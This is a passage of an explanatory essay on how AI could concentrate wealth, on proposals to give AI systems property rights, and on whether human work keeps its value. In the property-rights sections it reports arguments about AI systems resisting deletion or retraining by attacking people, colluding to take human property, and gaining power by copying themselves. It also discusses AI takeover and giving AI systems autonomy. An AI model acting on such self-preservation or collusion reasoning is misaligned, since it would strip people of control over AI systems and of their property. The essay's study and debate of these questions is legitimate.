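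Once nearly all income comes from capital, income becomes about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large population has everything. It equals the average gap between the holdings of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. For example, if half the population has nothing and the other half has equal amounts, the Gini coefficient is 0.5.

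Trammell and Patel give a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. If everyone owned the same mixture of assets, the income Gini would therefore rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But poorer people tend to own the kinds of assets that would gain least from automation. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A typical house is little use for making computers, robots or energy, and much of its value comes from being near other people. Without that proximity, the land under it may be worth little, since the price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

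Company shares would probably gain much more, and they are far less equally distributed. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of public stocks, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Even if holdings were equal within each of these groups, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.9, and inequality within the groups pushes it higher.

### Unequal saving and unequal returns

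Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to keep rising after full automation because people will not save equally or earn equal returns. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses, they say, inequality might instead settle at a very high level, with a Gini coefficient for income of 0.95.

Rich people have tended to save more, but the argument requires only that some people keep saving more than others, for any reason. Their wealth then grows faster, as the calculation about thrifty families in the previous section showed. At present, their saving also lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which helps everyone else. After full automation, saving would no longer correct inequality in this way, and people who had spent their capital could not earn it back by working.

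Wealth also concentrates when richer investors earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to their ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments. Even a small advantage matters over a long period. In 50 years, $1 million grows to about $47 million at 8% a year, while $1 billion grows to about $117 billion at 10%, so an investor who starts out 1,000 times as rich ends up about 2,500 times as rich.

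AI would give everyone good investment advice, but not necessarily access to the same investments. Young firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They connect this to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors cannot assess and which may lose its value if the firm describes it publicly. New founders currently displace some old fortunes, but this source of turnover would disappear if the entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by existing investors.

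Trammell has since become less worried about private firms. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he said that private companies still made up well under 20% of the value of all but the smallest US companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. Anthropic did so in November. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, describes the sale as the first chance for individual investors to buy into frontier AI, and Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that they received about 15% of the shares on offer. Ordinary savers were therefore not shut out, as the essay had warned they might be, but they bought at a price that already included years of growth. International Business Times' *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Could Make Early Investors Billions* (2026) contrasts their position with the possible multibillion-dollar gains of investors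 who bought much earlier.

### Who would end up owning everything

Attitudes to risk would also affect who ends up with the most. Trammell and Patel refer to the Kelly rule, a strategy for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose you can repeatedly bet on a coin that has a 60% chance of doubling your stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but the chance of surviving 20 rounds is only about 0.004%. Under the Kelly rule, you would stake 20% of your money each time, and it would typically grow by about 2% a round. If everyone has the same opportunities and saves at the same rate, those who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

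Inheritance would become much more important. Most people now save part of their wages for retirement, so each generation can build some wealth of its own. Without wages, children's wealth would depend on how much their parents had and how much of it they passed on. Heirs have often squandered large fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect owners to guard against this with trusts that limit how fast their descendants can spend. They also expect slow-spending charitable foundations to hold a growing share of wealth.

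The same logic applies between countries. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have many workers whose output rises quickly when firms bring in modern equipment and methods. If machines can replace those workers, investors have little reason to bring the equipment to poor countries. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

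Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only around 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Citizens of poor countries could still gain if they owned shares abroad. In the interview, Trammell thought their governments should start arranging this now, because small savings could buy a great deal in a fast-growing economy.

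### Why earlier fortunes faded

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI researcher Christiano (2014) tried to explain why the heirs of medieval merchants don't already own most of the world's wealth, as the power of patience and compound interest would seem to imply. He wrote more than a decade before Trammell and Patel's essay. He starts with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. In this model, patient owners gradually displace impatient ones, after which the distribution of resources stops changing.

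Christiano says the model fails today mainly because people are the most valuable resource, and nobody can own the next generation of them. Machine intelligence could remove each of the obstacles he lists.

| What erodes a fortune today | What machine intelligence might change |
|---|---|
| Each generation has different values from the last | Owners could give new machines their own values |
| Someone with 1% of the world's capital earns only 0.3% of its output, because most of the rest is wages | The same person would own 1% of the machines doing the work, and earn 1% of output |
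| Governments tax and redistribute large incomes | If machines gain political representation, an owner's machines could vote for the owner's values |
| Owners die, and their successors want different things | A machine manager could share its owner's values and last indefinitely |

The point about wages is the most secure, since it follows from a capital share near 100%. The political point is much more speculative, because a state could tax machines' owners without giving the machines a vote. Christiano considers the overall conclusion plausible but far from certain.

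Patel gives another reason old families fell behind. Before index funds, it was very hard to own a small piece of the whole economy, and a few businesses produced most of the growth of the past century. A family that didn't invest in them could save diligently and still decline. The same thing happened to the landowners in Beren's example. It could happen again if the fastest-growing firms of an automated economy don't yet exist, although owners who can easily buy shares in new firms would be better protected.

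### What happens to everyone else

Even if wealth were very unequal, a small tax on an enormously productive economy could give everyone a comfortable income, as long as the people in charge were willing to collect it.

Several writers doubt that they would be. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument by the blogger Rudolf, who later developed it in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Rudolf argues that modern states treat people well partly because they need them. Educated, free and prosperous citizens make a country richer and stronger, and they can strike or refuse to fight. If AI can do all the work, a state that spends money on its people instead of machines may fall behind its rivals.

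Rudolf also expects people without capital to lose their chance of overtaking people who have it. Talent is currently difficult to buy because exceptional people are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects, so a small group of them can beat a much richer company. But anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of an excellent AI worker. In the better outcomes, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well from a shared source of wealth but almost nobody can change their position.

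The argument about incentives is weaker while elections still work. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who vote but mostly no longer work, so economic usefulness can't be the only reason governments help people. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments would quite likely act, because voters who accept billionaires for the sake of economic growth may be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Rudolf's concern applies more clearly to the large part of the world's population without such a vote, and to the citizens of poor countries, who cannot vote where the machines are.

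Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even if the economy no longer needed them. That ability is a fragile basis for political rights. Kulveit replies, and Mowshowitz agrees, that people's share of useful military power would fall to zero along with their share of capital, and their threats would stop working.

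### Albrecht's objections

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share, perhaps to 70%. But he argues that the share would reach 100% only under much stronger assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which people have even a comparative advantage, or capital must grow forever.

Capital can grow forever only if an additional machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at about 3–5% a year. If returns ever fall below the sum of the two, people stop adding to the stock of capital, and capital's share of income settles below 100%.

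The production function given earlier shows why the condition is hard to meet. With σ at 2 and an initial capital share of one third, the return on capital falls towards a third of its starting level as capital accumulates. Suppose the return starts at 11% a year before depreciation, machines lose 5% of their value each year, and savers want 3%. Accumulation stops when the return falls to 8%. By then, capital per worker has nearly tripled and the capital share is about 46%. Easy substitution alone therefore doesn't produce the extreme outcome, and AI would also have to make capital much more productive.

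Rapid progress raises the required return, because a new AI chip may still work well next year but be worth far less once a better one appears. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, which would raise the required return to 33%. In the example, returns could stay above that level forever only if capital were about nine times as productive.

Trammell and Patel would expect a fully automated economy to pass this threshold, since they think interest rates would probably be many times higher than 5%. A robot that could build a copy of itself in a year would earn an annual return of roughly 100%. Shortages of land, energy or materials might eventually slow this copying, and Albrecht notes that growth cannot be unlimited if capital needs something in fixed supply. Trammell and Patel agree that natural resources will become scarce at some point but expect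 this to take a long time. The disagreement is unresolved because there is no data yet on self-copying factories.

Mowshowitz replies that Albrecht misses the point by asking how easily capital can substitute for labour when the scenario assumes it already has. This is a fair defence of Trammell and Patel's endpoint, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before it. The danger exists even if capital's share of income never reaches 100%. If that share settled at 70% and all capital were as concentrated as public stocks are now, the wealthiest 1% of Americans would receive about 38% of national income from capital alone.

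Albrecht also objects to taxing capital, the remedy Trammell and Patel prefer. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will respond to a tax by building fewer machines, and workers who still depend on those machines will earn less. Those lower wages would be a serious harm during the transition, but they don't make the predicted inequality less likely.

Workers might also keep a larger share of income if customers keep paying for work because a human does it. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, expects this to slow the fall in the labour share but not stop it. One reason is that companies keep inventing alternatives to products whose supply is limited. Coca-Cola Original had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, although many people are attached to it and its maker controls the supply. Another reason is that human-made entertainment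 takes up time that people could spend on something better. Trammell adds that inequality would be much the same if labour kept less than 5% of income, or if a few star performers earned most of labour's remaining share.

### The assumption that people stay the owners

The conclusion of Trammell and Patel's essay depends on AI systems remaining property, however capable they become. Human owners must receive the money that machines earn, courts must continue to enforce their claims to it, and the owners must still control how it is used. Trammell and Patel assume this more than they argue for it, describing future entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

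Critics such as Kulveit reject this assumption, as the previous section explained. The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that such powerful systems would still obey human owners and today's property laws. In the interview, Patel suggests that competition may favour the firms or AI systems most inclined to grow. Christiano also warns that influence could pass to "machines with alien values" during the transition.

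Human ownership could also become a formality without any change in the law. The trusts that Trammell and Patel expect would be designed to stop future generations from spending the money, and an AI system might be the ideal trustee because it would never be tempted to break the rules. Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to accumulate wealth but don't mention AI systems. Suppose a founder leaves $10 billion to such a trust, names her descendants as beneficiaries, and forbids anyone to replace the AI trustee. Her descendants might receive payments for centuries, but none of them could tell the trustee to use the money differently.

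## The view that AI systems should be allowed to own property

On the third view, letting AI systems own property would protect people, whereas the first two views treat such ownership as a threat or do not consider it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should give capable AI systems three rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, hold property, and sue anyone who harms them. Their argument is based on human safety, so it does not depend on whether machines are conscious or deserve anything. They reason that an AI system with no property has nothing to lose by fighting people, but may prefer to keep trading with them if it can earn and keep money.

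The argument concerns AI systems that have their own goals, can anticipate how people will respond, and have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. People don't need to bargain with weaker systems because they can reliably control them. A much stronger system could defeat humanity with almost no losses or risk, so no bargain would restrain it.

### Why each side would attack

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may change or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to change or delete any system that pursues goals of its own, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with 80% overlap. But a deleted system cannot achieve its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and perhaps the army would take the owner's side. The owner gets the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone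 who might help enforce it shares the risk of retaliation.

The model treats this as a game between people and AI, in which each can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. A limited attack invites a counter-attack, so each side would aim for permanent victory. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

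| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

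Only the order of the payoffs matters in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma. That order assumes that a winner can take the loser's resources, that striking first is better than defending, and that fighting destroys a lot, especially when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could also describe the situation, including some in which peace is easier. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

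Treating all AI systems as one player also makes conflict more likely in the model than it may be in practice. Salib and Goldstein defend this treatment for the case where one developer's system exists in millions of copies with identical goals. If there were many systems with different goals, some might side with people.

Legal penalties would not help much. An AI system that already expects deletion has little more to fear from a court.

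### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

The law could instead forbid owners to delete AI systems needlessly or rewrite their goals, much as it forbids cruelty to animals. Owners could still make the systems work for them around the clock. Under such a law, people in the model choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
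|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

With these numbers, the right does keep the peace. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. This peace is odd because people are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, its best move would be to attack.

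Salib and Goldstein reject this solution because it is fragile. The right works by transferring some of the payoff from people to the AI. In the example, the transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AI would rather fight, and less than 2,000, or people would rather leave the AI alone. Suppose a one-sided attack had a payoff of 3,999 instead of 5,000. The transfer would then have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, so no version of the right would work.

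The AI would also have little reason to trust the promise. People could repeal the right, and honouring it would require them to keep giving something up. If people expected AI systems to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to attack while they could still win.

### How contracts change the game

Contracts can benefit both sides. Salib and Goldstein start with an ordinary sale, in which a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers 3. If the sale goes through, each ends up with 3. But the buyer would do better by taking the goods without paying, and the seller would do better by taking the money without delivering. Unless a court can enforce the bargain, this is another prisoner's dilemma and no sale takes place. In the table, the buyer's payoff comes first.

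| | Seller keeps the goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't pay | 1 / 1 | 5 / 0 without a contract, 2 / 2 with one |
| Buyer pays | 0 / 5 without a contract, 2 / 2 with one | 3 / 3 |

A contract lets the injured party sue, so cheating brings 2 at most, and both do best by keeping their word.

A contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other might be unenforceable, because a breach could leave no court to hear the case. But courts could enforce small bargains. An AI system that wanted computing power might earn some by designing a vaccine, and then earn more with the next job. At present, its owner can forbid such a deal or confiscate the proceeds.

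Contract rights would be of little use to an AI system without property rights and protection from violence. If it could not own property, anyone could take what it earned. If others were free to destroy it, their offers would be closer to threats. Salib and Goldstein cite Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants whom it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a loan from someone in the Inquisition's prisons.

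With all three rights in place, people and AI systems can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack happens only once. Each side gains 3 from every sale, so after 1,667 sales it has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from an attack.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Mutual attack is still a stable outcome, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. But each side now prefers to trade if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before any AI system is dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would be good evidence that they meant to go on trading.

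Trade seems to make human groups more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence comes from groups with roughly similar abilities, so it is a weaker guide to what happens when one side quickly becomes much more capable.

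### How long trade would have to pay

The calculation with 1,667 sales gives a payment in the distant future the same value as one today. If each sale is instead worth δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more sales were necessary, but if δ is any lower, no number of sales is enough. With one sale a day, each side would have to value a gain a year away at 80% or more of the same gain today, which seems reasonable. With one sale a month, the figure would be over 99%. Trade therefore has to be frequent, or large relative to what an attacker could seize.

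The model may also understate the gain from late attacks. The article's appendix contains a three-round version in which trade yields 4 a round and a successful attack yields 10. A player who trades twice and then attacks finishes with 10, even though the two trades already earned 8. If attackers kept their earlier profits, attacking in the last round would bring their total to 18, compared with 12 for trading, so both sides would attack. Both would foresee this and attack in the earlier rounds too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. Peace is therefore at risk as soon as either side can foresee when trade will stop being worthwhile.

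That depends mainly on whether people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that human work could remain useful to far more capable machines through comparative advantage, which the next section explains. They accept that their argument fails if human work does not remain useful.

Even a secure peace could leave people with very little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to get 40% by fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5% of resources, it would expect about 90% from fighting and would reject any settlement that left people with more than about 10%.

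### Growth and the AI share of wealth

Salib and Goldstein also make an economic case in the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. They compare AI systems that cannot keep their earnings to serfs and other unfree workers. According to one estimate they cite, abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and GDP by nearly 18%. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because someone else keeps the proceeds. They also cannot move to the job where they would be most useful. Salib and Goldstein doubt, for example, that OpenAI would let its best models do research for its competitor Anthropic.

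Landlords did not choose what serfs wanted, but developers have considerable influence over what an AI system pursues. If they can train it to work as hard for its owner as it would for itself, the comparison with serfs is much weaker. Salib and Goldstein think this is unlikely without a scientific breakthrough, and they expect constant surveillance to be a poor substitute. Their point about jobs depends less on training, because even a perfectly obedient system will not work for a rival if its owner forbids it, though most owners would gladly rent their systems to the highest bidder.

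Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems could become very rich, but they argue that governments can tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether people or AI systems hold them. They also expect faster growth to make up for what people lose. If AI systems consumed half of all resources, people would still have more once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights.

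If AI rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, the economy would take about 36 years to become twice as large as it would otherwise have been, which would make up for AI systems consuming half of output. If they consumed 90%, the economy would have to be ten times as large, which would take about 120 years. If the human share kept falling by 2% a year, the fall would cancel the benefit of faster growth. The argument therefore works only if something stops the AI share from rising, and Salib and Goldstein suggest only taxation.

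A tax on AI systems is a zero-sum transfer. Salib and Goldstein consider people's promises of such transfers to AI systems unreliable, and AI systems' promises to pay taxes would be unreliable too if they became powerful enough to refuse. Moderate taxes might survive, since a government that still controls the courts can protect property and enforce contracts in return. Foreign companies already pay taxes to governments they cannot vote for.

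Property rights could also help an AI system to become powerful enough that it no longer needs peace, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights. AI systems might have to report how they use computing power, and they could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. A system that broke the rules could lose money or be unable to trade, as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence. These penalties work only on a system that has something to lose, so Salib and Goldstein think the rights have to come before the duties.

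### A stake in the rules

Salib and Goldstein's argument fails if human work becomes worthless. Guive Assadi makes an argument in *The case for AI property rights* that could still hold in that case. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody else's property would seem safe afterwards, so people would invest and work less.

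Assadi's historical example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops and tried to abolish money. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. A world war and a civil war also caused much of the damage, so the example does not show how much harm confiscation does by itself. Still, it is plausible that an AI system with savings and trading partners would have a reason to oppose robbing people, because it might be robbed next.

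Assadi also expects property rights to give companies a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want. If AI systems owned their wages, a developer could recover its training costs only if the systems chose to repay them, which aligned systems would do but misaligned ones might not.

This is a real incentive, but it rewards loyalty to the developer and not concern for people in general. If developers succeeded completely, their AI systems would hand over nearly all their wages, and the money would go to the same few owners as under the second view. Salib and Goldstein suggest instead that the law could give developers a share of what their systems earn. That would protect investment in AI, but it would weaken Assadi's incentive, because the developer would get paid either way.

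### Whether AI systems could rob people together

If AI systems agreed to respect one another's property but not people's, as Mowshowitz fears, they could avoid the danger Assadi describes. An AI system that joined in taking people's property would not have to fear losing its own next, because the agreement would protect it.

Assadi replies that such an agreement would be hard to reach. Even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they hide their strengths or cannot commit to keeping a promise. AI systems could show each other their code, but a neural network's code does not clearly reveal its intentions. They could build another AI to enforce the agreement, but one of them might secretly leave itself a way to control it.

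AI systems may still become much better than people at acquiring wealth. Assadi argues that a gap in ability need not lead to theft, since Amazon is vastly better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, and the seller is safe from Amazon. But both are subject to the same government, which would punish the theft. The comparison is less reassuring if AI systems come to control the courts.

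Assadi also asks why competition would divide people from AI systems, when mixed groups of both could equally well compete with each other. Denying AI systems rights might itself create that division. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti, whose first ruler after independence ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

The history of the Cherokees, which Assadi discusses, is harder to fit into this argument. They had treaties with the US government and had taken up modern farming, yet the government took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi says this also harmed Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and the wars that followed were worse. But white Americans did not generally start to fear for their own farms. A rule that protects only one group can evidently last a long time if the people it excludes cannot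 do much damage.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how AI systems enter the economy. Assadi concludes that they would be most likely to rob people if a separate and extremely powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly, and much less likely if many different systems gradually joined human organisations. If a single system outgrew everyone else, it would have no partners to scare off by stealing and no reason to respect property. In an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%. The argument is weaker if the chance is higher than that.

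Assadi's argument also covers only confiscation. AI systems could respect every human's property rights and still end up with most of the world's wealth by saving more and trading better, as the first view predicts.

### Whether company-like rights would lead to more

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any rights for AI systems would lead to people losing power. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. They distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from "juristic" persons such as companies, which have rights because granting them is useful. Scholars traditionally trace the idea of a fictional legal person to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in a 1250 commentary that a monastery could have certain rights, but not the same kind as a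 human being, because it had no soul.

Much of the paper argues that current AI systems don't qualify as natural persons, because they probably aren't conscious or, if they are, lack the lasting and unified experience that personhood requires. Salib and Goldstein want rights for AI systems on practical grounds, so this argument doesn't count against their proposal, though the part about juristic persons does.

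Hoel and Aguirre expect limited rights for AI systems to expand. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel notes that people see a mind in an AI system far more readily than in a company, and that an AI system can argue loudly for its own rights. Some systems would use their existing rights to obtain more. Since rights are meant to free their holder from control, each new right would leave people with less power over AI. The right to vote would be the extreme case, because an AI system could copy itself until it outvoted everyone.

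Hoel is most immediately concerned about companies run by an AI system alone, which Delaware is considering allowing. Over several centuries, companies have acquired many of the rights of people, and in the US they can spend money to influence elections. An AI system in charge of a company could use all of these rights even if no law mentioned rights for AI.

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have economic rights but take no firm position on political ones. They point out that immigrants and foreign companies can own property and enforce contracts without being able to vote, which shows that the two kinds of rights can be separated. But an AI system that acquired an American company would get both unless the law prevented it, and this is a serious difficulty for their position. Their ban on buying political influence would prevent this, if it survived lobbying by the people who profit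 from AI-run companies.

The history of companies also suggests that giving AI systems property rights need not lead to giving them every other right. American companies have had plenty of time and money to press for more rights, but they still cannot vote in federal elections.

Salib and Goldstein think people could take the rights back if necessary. If AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would probably unite against them, and legal rights would not stand in the way. This is plausible after a violent attack, but much less plausible if AI systems buy assets slowly and legally for decades. There may be no single moment when people see that something has gone wrong, and many of them may already depend on the income by the time they do.

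Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for AI systems with the fundamental rights of natural persons. Courts already weigh one person's rights against another's safety. Permanently deleting such a system might be hard to justify, but suspending it while keeping its software and memory intact would be lawful in almost every case that matters for safety.

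Rights therefore need not prevent people from stopping a dangerous AI system, but switching a system off is a poor way to control its wealth. The system could still own its assets while it was off, and if it managed a power grid or a large pension fund, switching it off might hurt people more than leaving it on.

Hoel and Aguirre want humans to stay in control of every AI system. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be understandable in court, so that nobody can use the systems to escape liability. They recommend designing AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, to avoid wronging a machine that might be conscious.

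### Whether a peaceful transfer would be a loss

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions the assumption that people must keep most of the world's wealth. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he suggests that when AI agents ask for autonomy, people could grant it instead of tightening control. Under this proposal, AI systems would eventually have many of the rights of human adults, including ownership of themselves. This goes well beyond Salib and Goldstein's three rights.

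Barnett also argues that a peaceful shift of wealth and influence to AI systems need not be bad. He means a shift in which people would lose much of their relative wealth, status and authority but keep their lives and legal rights. This resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people may even grow richer.

One reason to agree with Barnett is that every generation leaves its wealth to successors whose values differ from its own, and most people don't regard this as a catastrophe. Another is that AI systems might have lives that can go well or badly. If so, their wealth could do some good even when no human benefits from it.

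Both reasons have limits. Parents can shape and love their children, and living people have a say in how quickly the next generation takes over, but neither is guaranteed with AI systems. The appeal to the welfare of AI systems holds only if they have any. If Hoel and Aguirre are right that today's systems probably have no experiences, resources that passed to them would benefit nobody unless those resources came back to people or animals.

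If AI systems did have experiences, even those with good values could lower people's standard of living. Suppose that the electricity one household uses could support a thousand happy digital minds. An AI system that cared about everyone's welfare equally might want to buy that electricity for them, and the more strictly it followed this value, the less it would leave for the household. To protect their standard of living, people would also need secure property of their own, or AI systems that gave some priority to human beings.

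## The view that human work will keep its value

On the fourth view, most people will keep earning a living from work, so neither danger will arrive soon or in full. People with wages can save and buy assets, so who has money depends less on who owns the machines. They also have something to sell to AI systems, which Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace through trade requires.

Some people hold this view because they think customers will always want to buy certain things from other people. Others point to tasks that machines can't do, which become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper, or to how slowly institutions change. Those tasks protect wages only as long as machines can't do them, and slow institutions only until they adapt, but customers could still prefer people even if machines could do every job.

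### Work that customers want from people

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson starts with farming. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1% did, and food was abundant and cheap. People had moved into much better-paid work that nobody could have imagined beforehand, such as professional podcasting, Thompson's own example. This history is good evidence that an economy can lose most of its existing jobs without running out of work. But it is little evidence of what happens if machines can do the new jobs too, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

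Thompson's main argument is that people will prefer human artists, podcasters and lovers even when robots are technically better, because the human source is part of what they value. He also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency. They worry about inequality in a world where everyone has plenty, so they must think envy will survive abundance, and Thompson replies that the desire for other people should survive it too. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't establish how much people would spend on each other, and Trammell and Patel are also concerned about who has influence over the future.

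In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist who works on AGI at Google DeepMind, uses "relational sector" for work in which the human is part of the product, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. The richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth in 2022, but the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, spending should shift toward these categories. Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-generated one.

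These sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the US. That number overstates the protected work, because customers may care about only part of each job. Patients might want a doctor to deliver the diagnosis but be happy for software to fill in the insurance forms. Findings about art prints also may not apply to work as different as nursing. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that nobody has yet collected the data needed to tell which jobs are relational.

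In theory, even a mild preference for people could matter enormously. Trammell illustrates this with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. Suppose that L stays at 1, because the number of people is limited, and that prices reflect the benefit of one more unit. Human services then get 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10, because by then another machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

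Trammell nevertheless expects new products to push labour's share down. Commenting on Imas's essay, he points out that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Societies have since become hundreds of times richer, yet performers still get close to 0% of spending. A Mongolian economist in 1400 who assumed that no new goods would appear might have predicted that people would tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend all their money on singers.

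Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example, and that most households bought factory goods because they couldn't afford anything else. He also claims less than Thompson does, accepting that labour's total share may shrink and arguing only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies. That would be enough to keep many people in work, but it helps less if the largest fortunes belong to people who don't spend them. Patel notes that the very rich buy human services but keep most of their wealth invested, and robots could build whatever they invest in.

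### Tasks that machines cannot do

If software takes over nine tenths of a job, the worker can spend all day on the rest. Suppose an accountant does ten one-hour tasks for each client and software takes over nine of them. The accountant can now serve ten times as many clients. Whether the profession grows depends on how strongly demand responds to price. It doubles if lower fees bring in twenty times as many clients, but shrinks by 70% if they bring in only three times as many. Patel contrasts software, which people seem to want more of as it gets cheaper, with food, which they stop buying when they have eaten enough.

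Pay also depends on which tasks disappear. Imas cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on two earlier cases. Accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, but fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

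Checking what machines produce could be one of the tasks left to people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "verification cost disease", in which wages can rise for the few people able to judge AI output. The name comes from Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services such as live theatre to become relatively expensive because they can't raise productivity as factories do. People who check AI output would keep this wage advantage only until machines could reliably check each other.

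In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give the fullest formal treatment of bottlenecks. They divide work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing they require, and assume that machines take over the least demanding ones first. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. Automation then pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, and down by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

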